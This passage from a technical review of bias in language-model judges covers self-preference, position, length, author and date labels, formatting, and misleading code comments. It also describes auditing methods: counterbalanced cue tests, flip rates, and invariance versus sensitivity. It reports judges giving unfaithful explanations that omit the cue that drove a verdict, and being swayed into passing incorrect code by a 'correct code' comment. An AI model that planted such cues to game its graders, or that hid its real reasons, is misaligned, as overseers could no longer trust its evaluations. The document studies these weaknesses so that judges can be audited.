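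Newer models can still show strong self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, which a computer could then check. For each judge, they calculated how often it predicted a pass on tests that the program failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the related open model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but slightly below 1 for two of the other judges.

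GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio concerns a small share of its verdicts. On IFEval, where the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. On medical conversations, where no program could check the criteria, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, which could be enough to change the order of leading models.

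A high ratio may be due less to favoritism than to the model making the same mistake when it writes and when it judges. A model that misreads a programming problem will write a program that fails, and the same misreading can lead it to expect that program to pass. Substituting another model's failed program doesn't rule this out, because that program may fail for a different reason. Either way, the judge is too lenient toward its own work, so the distinction makes little difference to someone choosing a judge.

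Chae and colleagues had models judge selections of story elements instead of written text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026, repeatedly picked 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, so no selection carried the writing style of the model that made it. Each model then rated all the selections without knowing which model had made them. The models' tastes differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

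Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated that model's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore estimated how lenient each judge was and how good each model's selections were, then measured how much extra credit judges gave their own selections. Across all ten judges, the extra was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A separate analysis kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them, and it also found no significant self-preference.

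In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For full-length research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

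Familiarity can't explain why a label changes the verdict on identical content. Chae and colleagues argue that the first experiment is also evidence against familiarity, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. That argument is weaker, because a model's prose is predictable to it mostly through the wording, which the experiment had removed.

*Fairness or Fluency?* tested the role of perplexity in another bias, a preference for English answers over Chinese ones. The difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, accounting for at most 16% of the variation. The judge still favored English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own output, and was much stronger when the judge compared two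 answers side by side than when it checked one against a list.

These results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. Hiding the author's name removes the effect of labels, but the judge can still respond to style or share the author's mistakes. Using a different model from the same developer as the judge may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them. Asking the judge to reason at length before its verdict helped in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but Roytburg and colleagues found little benefit once they controlled for the judge's errors.

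### Position and length inside the judge

All of these experiments use a judge's verdicts to infer what it relies on. Mukherjee and Sitaram also altered the internal computations of 41 of their judges. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one part of the text to another, and the model stores its intermediate results in long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change the activations partway through and see whether the verdict changes.

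For position, they used ablation, which means disabling a component while the rest of the model runs as usual. They ranked the attention heads by their effect on position bias and disabled the highest-ranked ones, which reduced the position gap by 33% to 54%. Disabling any part of a network might disrupt its verdicts, so they also disabled heads at random, which reduced the gap by only about 3%. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the gap by 51% on others, so the same heads seem to matter across tasks. But roughly half of the bias remained, so it must also arise in other ways.

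For length, they looked for a direction in the activations. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict length from the activations, h, and took its weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction u. They then projected this direction out, which means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). This removes whatever the model had stored along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

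Projecting out the length direction moved the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, leaving a preference for shorter answers about a quarter as strong as the original preference for longer ones. The projection therefore overcorrected the bias, which Mukherjee and Sitaram describe as removed. This may be because the direction also represents properties that correlate with length, such as completeness.

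The projection did not make the judges agree with human labels more often. This fits the Gaussian example, in which removing a cue doesn't improve the reading of quality. But the activations contain more information about quality than the verdicts reflect. On the misleading LLMBar pairs, where the verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, a small classifier trained on the activations was right 68.6% of the time, even after Mukherjee and Sitaram had removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Part of what looks like a poor reading of quality may therefore arise between the middle of the network and the verdict. However, the classifier learned from human labels in the same benchmark, and its accuracy doesn't show that the judges use this information.

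Ablation is slow because it requires running the model again for each component. Researchers often use a faster substitute, direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component adds directly to the final scores for the possible verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the two methods' rankings of components had a correlation of only 0.31. The components with the highest attribution scores were around layer 30, while those whose removal had the largest effect were around layer 18.

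Attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the verdict score, but a component can also affect the verdict by changing what later layers compute. Suppose that disabling an early head would shift the score by 1, with 0.18 coming from what the head adds directly and 0.82 from its effect on later layers. Attribution would assign 0.18 to the head and the rest to the later layers. These proportions match the measured average, in which 82% of the biased effect was indirect. An auditor who used attribution to decide which heads to disable would therefore tend to pick components that pass the bias on and miss the ones where it starts.

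## Testing whether a judge follows a cue

An auditor can test whether a judge follows a cue, without access to the judge's internals, by changing the cue while keeping the quality of the answers the same and seeing whether the verdicts change. Geirhos and colleagues used a similar test with their stars and moons.

### The procedure

1. Choose the cues. Start with those that must not matter under the rubric, especially any that one of the systems under comparison displays more than the others.
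2. Make pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue.
3. Check the pairs. People who don't know which version is the edited one decide whether the correct verdict is the same for both. For code, a computer can check this by running both versions.
4. Counterbalance. Give each label to each answer in turn, and show the answers in both orders.
5. Repeat some unedited items to find out how often the judge disagrees with itself.
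6. Run the judge with the prompt and settings it will have in use.
7. Report the direction and size of the shift for each cue, with an interval.

Without counterbalancing, the answer labelled "expert" might always come first. A judge that favours that label would then give the same verdicts as one that favours the first answer.

Random order also protects the human check from people who always pick the same position. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had three people, including the author, choose between formatted and plain versions of the same 30 answers. One volunteer chose "Response 1" every time. Because the order was random, these choices split into 14 votes for formatting and 16 for plain text. Soumik discarded them. If the formatted version had always come first, all 30 of the volunteer's votes would have gone to formatting.

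The repeats are necessary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 17 judges several times on the same items at temperature 0. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, an average of 5% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the item, and one judge reached 8%. They had switched off caching, which can return a stored verdict and make a judge look perfectly consistent.

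### Flips and net shift

Suppose an auditor has 100 pairs of answers and wants to know whether a judge favors answers labelled as new. The judge sees each pair twice, with the "new" and "old" labels swapped the second time, and it changes its choice in 20 pairs. When the auditor repeats the same prompts unchanged, the judge changes its choice in 8 pairs.

In 16 of the 20 flips, the judge picked whichever answer had the "new" label. In the other 4, it picked whichever had the "old" label. So

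flip rate = (16 + 4)/100 = 20%

net shift = (16 − 4)/100 = 12 percentage points

The net shift also equals a difference in selection rates. If the judge picks the first answer in 56 pairs when that answer is "new" and in 44 when it is "old", the difference is 12 points. The standard error of the net shift is

√(20 − 12²/100)/100 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points. The label almost certainly helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 pairs, and a test with 100 pairs will often miss a shift of 5 points.

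Someone comparing two chatbots needs the net shift, because it measures the advantage a label gives to the answers that carry it. Someone using the judge to approve individual answers also needs the flip rate, which measures how often the verdict changes when the label changes but the answers don't.

The net shift should be compared with zero, and the flip rate with the repeat flip rate. Here 8 of the 20 flips would probably have happened anyway. Random flips don't favor either label, so about 4 of those 8 should go each way. Removing them leaves 12 flips toward "new" and none toward "old", which suggests that the label shifted the judge's choices consistently in one direction.

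If the 20 flips had split 10 and 10, the net shift would be zero, but there would still be 12 more flips than on a plain repeat. The label could then be helping some answers and hurting others. For example, a judge might penalize a medical answer for an old date but favor a short story with one. An auditor needs both numbers to detect this, because the net shift alone would hide it and the flip rate alone wouldn't distinguish it from a consistent preference for new answers.

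### Labels for author and date

Marioriyad and colleagues tested the invented labels described earlier on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Six judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, picked the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. There were six kinds of label: source (expert, human, language model or unknown), date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

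The table gives LitBench results for three of these families. Each cell shows the shift toward the favored label in percentage points, followed by the share of the judge's explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
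| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted 30 points toward the answer dated 2025 and Llama 3 shifted 37, but neither mentioned the date in its explanations. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and still shifted 32 points, and Gemma 3 mentioned it in 46% and shifted 37. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted the least of these five, by 13 points, and never mentioned the date.

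Source had less effect on ELI5, at least for GPT-4o, which shifted 6 points toward human over language-model authors. The word "expert" had a stronger effect. GPT-4o shifted 18 points when choosing between an expert and an unknown source, compared with 7 between an ordinary human and an unknown source. Judges also tended to favor older authors, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on LitBench, where no judge mentioned the author's age.

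Gender had little effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points and no mentions. The shifts for ethnicity were also small and went in both directions.

Shifts of 30 points or more are too large to be chance. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around a 30-point shift extends at least 9 points either way. But GPT-4o's 6-point preference for human authors on ELI5 could be chance if even a few of its verdicts flipped at random, and so could the shifts for gender.

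Marioriyad and colleagues define "verdict shift rate" inconsistently. In the text, it is the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped (a flip rate), but in the tables it is the difference between two selection rates (a net shift). The reported numbers must be net shifts, because some are negative and a proportion can't be.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper on two judges, also lists the selection rates themselves. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was dated 2025 and in 42% when it was dated 1950. The net shift is therefore 30 points, but the flip rate could be from 30% to 86%.

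These selection rates also show why an auditor should counterbalance the order of the answers as well as their labels. Both papers swap the labels but keep the answers in the same order. On LitBench, GPT-4o chose the first story 77% of the time when it had the newer date and 61% when it had the older one, so it usually chose the first story with either date. A judge that always chose the first story would show no shift when the labels were swapped, even if the date strongly affected it in closer choices.

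The papers also differ on where recency matters more. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that labels, including recency, have stronger effects in creative writing. Averaged across all labels and judges, the shifts were larger there, at about 23 points on LitBench and 18 on ELI5. But for recency, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 all shifted less on LitBench than on ELI5. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which shifted 71 points on LitBench, whereas no judge shifted more than 51 points on ELI5 for any label.

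*The Silent Judge* reports that recency matters more for factual questions than for creative writing, with Gemini 2.5 Flash shifting 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench. GPT-4o's recency shifts are identical in the two papers, so they may come from the same runs and shouldn't count as a replication. A stronger effect on factual questions would make some sense, because an explanation actually written in 1950 is more likely to be out of date than a story from that year is to be bad.

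### What a judge's reasons can show

Explanations that don't mention a label are poor evidence that the judge ignored it. GPT-4o's explanations on ELI5 never mentioned the date, so an auditor reading all of them would have found no sign of a 30-point shift.

A judge mentioning a cue is also poor evidence that the cue influenced its verdict. On ELI5, Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma 3 referred to it in 25%, and its net shift was zero. A judge may mention a label only to dismiss it, or repeat it because it is in the prompt.

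Marioriyad and colleagues treat a large shift in verdicts, combined with few mentions of the cue, as a sign that the explanations are unfaithful, meaning that they leave out what drove the verdict. This is reasonable for the judge's explanations as a set but less so for any single one, because an explanation that leaves out the date may be accurate if the verdict stays the same when the labels are swapped. A more informative measure would be how often the explanations mention the cue among pairs whose verdict flipped.

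The prompt may also have discouraged the judge from mentioning the cue. It asked the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why the chosen answer was better, which invites reasons about content. It also required the judge to give its choice before its reason. Because a language model writes its output in order, the written reason could not affect the choice. Asking for the reason first might change both the explanations and the verdicts.

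A judge's explanations are still useful for finding errors that a reader can check, such as a claim that an answer omits a deadline when the answer includes it. They can also suggest cues to test. But to find out whether a cue affected the verdict, the auditor has to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes.

### Cues inside the answer

Labels, such as a note about the author's education, are easy to swap because they are separate from the text being judged. Cues in the wording are harder to isolate, but they matter more in practice because real answers differ in wording and rarely come with such labels.

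In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how apologetic and verbose phrasing affected 11 judges that had to decide which of two sources of text was safer. In the most extreme case, apologetic language alone skewed a judge's preference by 98%. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant than smaller ones. The effect may be so large because chatbots often apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe answer.

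The correct verdict is easier to establish for code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 programming problems in each of five languages, and removed all the comments. They then made six kinds of change that did not affect the program's behavior, such as adding a comment or renaming the variables. For the comments that misdescribed the task, they compiled the code and had people check that the program itself was unchanged. Eight judges, all from 2025 or earlier, decided whether each program was correct. The results for GPT-4o on Python show the direction of each effect.

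| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment: written by an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment: written by a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| An extra function that never runs | 77.7% | 32.8% |

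The words "correct code" led GPT-4o to accept nearly half of the incorrect programs. Comments that misdescribed the task led it to reject correct programs more often. In Java, they cut its accuracy on correct programs by 26.7 points, the largest drop that Moon and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. Averaged over correct and incorrect Python programs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.9% without any comment, 71.6% with "correct code" and 71.5% with the misleading comments. But the share of all programs it accepted rose from 60.8% without any comment to 70.6% with "correct code", and fell to 39.0% with the misleading comments.

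Meaningless variable names made the judges more lenient in many cases, although such names make code harder to read. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 36.5% of the incorrect Python programs in their original form and 48.2% after the renaming. Moon and colleagues found that even two-letter names had some effect, and that the effect grew with the length of the names. The effects persisted when the researchers asked the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict.

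Soumik tested formatting by showing judges 50 answers both as plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. The formatted version originally came first in every pair, but Soumik later added copies with the order reversed, so position can't explain these scores.

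The two remaining human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human figure is rough because the annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude always chose the formatted version for mathematics and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing. Some of the effect may therefore reflect a real gain in readability.

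Judges have also passed answers with almost nothing in them, so a test set should include a few near-empty ones.

### Two conflicting results on length

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has become very small. They tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and found no correlation above about 0.01 between length and verdict. But Soumik found that three of five judges strongly preferred padded answers. All five were among the 21, so a difference in models can't explain the conflict.

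| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer version (Soumik) | Same, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

The studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, in which the longer one may also be better or worse, and correlated the verdict with the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. Soumik compared short answers with expanded versions meant to add no new facts, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one.

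That difference alone probably doesn't explain correlations so close to zero. Longer answers often win on ordinary pairs, and Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictor correctly predicted about two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench. If a judge agreed with 83% of those votes, and its errors were unrelated to the predictor's, the two would agree on about 61% of the pairs. This is only a hint, because surface form includes more than length, but even an unbiased judge would normally show some correlation with length.

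The most likely problem is how the analysis combined the two orders. Suppose answer X is 200 words longer than answer Y, and a judge always picks the longer answer. With X first, the length difference (first answer minus second) is +200 and the verdict is "first". With Y first, the difference should become −200 and the verdict "second". Positive differences then go with "first" and negative ones with "second", so length difference and verdict are strongly correlated.

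But if the analyst swaps the answers and leaves the recorded difference at +200, that difference is paired with "first" in one run and "second" in the other. The two runs cancel, so the correlation is zero even for a judge that follows only length. The correlation is also zero if the analyst updates the length difference but translates the verdicts back into "X" and "Y".

Norman and colleagues ran both orders, but their definition of the measure doesn't make clear whether they re-oriented length and verdict together. Their correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, even for a judge that ignores length, yet the largest of their 21 values is about half that. All the judges saw the same pairs, so an unusually lucky sample could explain the small values, but so could cancellation. Norman and colleagues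 plan to release every verdict, which would let someone recalculate the correlations. They caution that their result applies to a single pairwise prompt. Until someone rules out cancellation, the result is weak evidence that judges ignore length.

Soumik's results also have problems. The model that wrote the expanded versions sometimes shortened the answer instead, so 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the original. An earlier analysis always counted the answer in the first slot as the longer one, so it credited some preferences to the wrong answer. Soumik corrected the scores using the actual lengths, but one summary in the paper still describes every judge as preferring concise answers.

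With only 50 pairs, the standard error of each score can be as large as 0.14. The scores of Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's may not be. Claude's score of −0.12 is compatible with no preference, and it rose to +0.06 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 under the same prompt. These results don't show that Claude or GPT-4o prefers short answers.

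Soumik also paired 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, which could mean that they recognize truncated answers or that they prefer long ones. The padded pairs are a better test of length preference, provided that the padding adds nothing. On the present evidence, some judges favor longer versions, and the effect depends on the model and the prompt.

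### When an edit changes more than the cue

Filler added to lengthen a claim may also change its meaning. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad scientific claims with filler that was meant to leave their content unchanged. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which implies that a finding is established, and "as is often observed", which implies that it is common. Three people read the padded sentences without knowing which version was the original, and the majority judged that the padding had changed the strength or scope of the claim in 31 of 46 cases (67.4%).

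A perfect judge would have changed its verdict wherever the padding turned a supported claim into an unsupported one, and the test would have counted each of those correct changes as length bias.

Chen and colleagues revised the model's instructions three times without solving the problem. They then wrote a program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list, and regenerated the sentences. The same readers now saw a change in 5 of 46 cases (10.9%).

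The readers still didn't agree. One thought that a sentence claimed more if it described something more precisely, for example by adding a short explanation after a name. That reader marked 32 of the 46 sentences as changed, and the other two marked almost none. The instructions hadn't covered such cases, so nobody was clearly wrong. Agreement on both kinds of edit that added length stayed below the required 75%, so Chen and colleagues dropped those edits from the test. They kept the edits to formatting, register and word order, on which the readers agreed at least 97% of the time.

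## Testing whether a judge notices a change in quality

Testing whether a judge changes its verdict when it should requires edits that make an answer better or worse under the rubric. Cue tests can't show this because their edits don't change the correct verdict.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues describe a judge by two proportions. Let J(x) be its verdict on an item x under a fixed criterion, and let Tx be the same item after an edit T. Then

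S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)) for edits that preserve the construct

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)) for edits that change the construct

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. If a judge keeps its verdict after 95 of 100 harmless edits and changes it after 30 of 100 harmful ones, S is 0.95 and R is 0.30. A different set of edits could give the same judge different values, so the numbers mean little without a description of the edits.

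The idea comes from behavioural testing, which checks how a system's output responds to controlled changes in its input. Chen and colleagues credit the pair of tests to *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020), which distinguished tests where a language model's output should stay the same from tests where it should move in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their tests for models that perform tasks, not for judges.

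Two useless judges get opposite scores:

- A judge that always returns the same verdict has J(Tx) = J(x) for every edit, so S = 1 and R = 0.
- A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has J(Tx) ≠ J(x) for every edit, so S = 0 and R = 1.

The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges. It is also 0.5 for a judge that ignores the content and changes its verdict at random after 30% of edits, since S is 0.7 and R is 0.3.

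A single number based on S and R can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one, although Chen and colleagues argue that none can. The smaller of the two is 0 for the constant judge, 0 for the one that always changes, and 1 for a perfect judge. But it doesn't show whether S or R is the low one, and an auditor needs to know that to fix the problem.

Even a judge with S = 1 and R = 1 can be wrong every time. If it fails every good answer and passes every bad one, it keeps its verdict after harmless edits and changes it after harmful ones. An auditor can rule this out by checking some of the original verdicts, or by counting a change only if it goes in the right direction.

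### What independence means

Chen and colleagues also prove that S and R are logically independent. For any s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after a harmful one. Neither rule restricts the other because they apply to different edits, so this judge has S = s and R = r. A judge could therefore pass every cue test with S = 0.99 and still have any value of R.

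The imaginary judge has to be told whether each edit is harmful or harmless, but a real judge has only the text, and the same habits can affect both S and R. For example, a judge whose scores move easily may respond to more edits of both kinds, while a judge that reads carefully may respond to the harmful ones and ignore the harmless ones. The proof rules out a guaranteed relationship between S and R, but they may still correlate in practice.

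For the same reason, the proof doesn't show how improving S would affect R. Chen and colleagues expect that remedies for inconsistency, such as combining several runs or several judges, would raise S without raising R, but they had only planned the experiment to test this, not run it. Averaging several scores might raise R too, because it reduces random variation and so might let an auditor treat a smaller drop in score as a real change without adding false alarms.

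### Comparing judges at the same invariance

With most judges, an auditor can trade invariance for sensitivity by moving the pass mark. Suppose a judge scores five well-supported claims from 0 to 10, then scores two edited versions of each, one reworded without changing the meaning and one overstated.

| Claim | Original | Reworded | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
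| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

With a pass mark of 6, all the original and reworded claims pass, so S = 1. Overstating claims 2 and 3 makes them fail, so R = 2/5, or 0.4.

With a pass mark of 8, claims 1, 2 and 3 pass in their original form. Rewording changes the verdict only on claim 3, so S = 0.8. Overstating changes the verdict on all three, so R = 0.6. The judge's scores are the same as before, but its sensitivity is 50% higher.

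A pass mark of 7 gives S = 0.6 and R = 0.6, which is worse than a pass mark of 8. Plotting the best R available at each level of S gives a curve that Chen and colleagues call the validity frontier.

Suppose another judge's curve has R = 0.2 at S = 1, 0.4 at S = 0.8 and 0.6 at S = 0.6. This judge is worse than the first because it loses more invariance to reach a sensitivity of 0.4 or 0.6. But if its developer chose the setting with R = 0.6 and the first judge had a pass mark of 6, the worse judge would have the higher measured sensitivity, 0.6 against 0.4.

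A fairer comparison sets a minimum for S and takes the highest R each judge can reach while meeting it. With a minimum of 0.8, the first judge reaches an R of 0.6 and the other reaches 0.4. If a commercial model has no adjustable threshold, auditors can still do this by asking it for a score and applying the pass mark themselves.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues used this method to test whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One model edited well-supported sentences, and a model from another family checked the edits. The seven judges came from neither family.

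Some edits widened a claim to cover more cases. Others made a claim sound more certain without changing which cases it covered, for example by turning "results suggest M may reduce noise" into "M reduces noise".

Three annotators then compared the original and edited versions of 478 sentences without knowing which was which. They said which version, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, two annotators agreed on 85.2% of the pairs. Agreement was about 90% for scope edits and 89% for commitment edits, both above the required 75%.

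By majority vote, the annotators confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim. Nearly half of the failures came from edits that restated a single observation as a lasting property. The annotators confirmed 26 of those 45 edits. They generally agreed with one another, but they often agreed that the claim was no stronger. Without the human check, a judge that correctly kept its verdict after such an edit would have seemed to miss an overstatement.

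Chen and colleagues dropped the faulty edits to length, which left 96 harmless edits. They required each judge to have an S of at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R for wider scope | R for stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
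| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 43.9% of the harmful edits.

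The harmless edits also give a baseline for how often a judge changes its verdict without detecting a change in quality. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its verdict after 14.0% of the edits that strengthened commitment and 9.4% of the harmless ones, so it responded to stronger commitment only slightly more often than to a change of formatting, register or word order.

All seven judges were more sensitive to wider scope than to stronger commitment, although the difference was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. The average difference was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Chen and colleagues had predicted a difference of 0.33, with R at 0.57 for scope and 0.24 for commitment. Their prediction for commitment was close, but the judges did far worse on scope than predicted.

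| Edit | Kind | R, averaged over the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to an adjacent domain | Scope | 0.445 |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Commitment | 0.379 |
| Restate one observation as a standing property | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Commitment | 0.235 |
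| Remove a hedge ("may") | Commitment | 0.210 |

Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues expected judges to miss it when a claim was made stronger, because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves no suspicious word. The results don't fit that explanation well. Judges noticed removed conditions more often than they noticed some scope edits, and they usually missed added intensifiers, which are suspicious words.

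The division into scope and commitment may not be the best one either. It accounts for 40% of the variation among the seven kinds of edit. Grouping the edits by whether they change an explicit statement of scope or a word expressing certainty or degree accounts for 50%, but Chen and colleagues thought of that grouping only after seeing the results.

Edit length could also explain the difference between scope and commitment edits, since scope edits tended to lengthen a sentence and commitment edits to shorten it. However, the difference remained both among edits that lengthened the sentence (0.149) and among edits that shortened it (0.073).

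### Limits of the seven-judge experiment

All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the averages may understate what stronger judges can do. The experiment also covers only one construct, overstatement in scientific claims. Chen and colleagues drew the claims from four domains but report only combined figures, so readers can't tell whether sensitivity varied by domain. Every harmful edit made a claim stronger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges would notice a correction to an overstated claim.

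Some judges used the scoring scale so coarsely that there was little choice of pass mark. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable settings. Its S was 0.979, well above the minimum, because no available setting increased sensitivity while still meeting that minimum. Part of its low R may therefore come from coarse scoring, since a judge can detect a small difference and still give both versions the same score.

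Claude Haiku 4.5 made finer distinctions on the scale but scored inconsistently. At temperature 0, it gave the same item the same score only 41% of the time. Random variation can't explain most of its sensitivity, though, because that variation would also affect its verdicts after harmless edits, and only 8.3% of those edits changed the verdict.

The values of S are uncertain too. An S of 0.906 means that a judge kept its verdict after 87 of 96 edits. The standard error is about 0.03, so the true value could be below the 0.90 minimum. Because no edits to length passed the human check, S doesn't measure whether padding changes a judge's verdict.

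The abstract also says that prompting a model for accuracy affects scope and commitment in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues predicted this effect but did not measure it.

### Degraded answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni et al., 2024) introduced FBI, a framework that adds known faults to answers and checks whether judges detect them. This earlier work qualifies Chen and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured sensitivity in judges. Elsewhere, they claim more narrowly that their contribution is measuring S and R together on text, with people deciding which edits should change the verdict.

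*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers run both kinds of test on their own judge. The tool can edit the judge's instructions, its rubric, the question or the answer. Its built-in catalogue has 16 kinds of harmless edit, such as paraphrasing the prompt or reordering the rubric, and 7 kinds of harmful edit. The harmful edits include adding a factual inconsistency, removing the end of an answer, replacing an answer with a needless refusal, and adding a requirement to the question that the existing answer doesn't meet.

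The tool first runs the judge several times on the unedited items to see how much its verdicts vary. It then counts a harmful edit as detected only if the verdict gets worse. This is stricter than R, which counts a change in either direction. The tool doesn't apply harmful edits in pairwise comparisons, because a damaged answer may still be better than the answer it is compared with.

Hassell and colleagues tested three judges on three datasets. The judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10 and marked solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems as correct or incorrect. The third dataset, Search Arena, contains pairs of answers that required a web search. The ranges below cover two runs, one with edits written by Qwen3.8-Max and one with edits written by Kimi K3.

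| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Degradations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6–56.0% | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.0–59.1% | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% |
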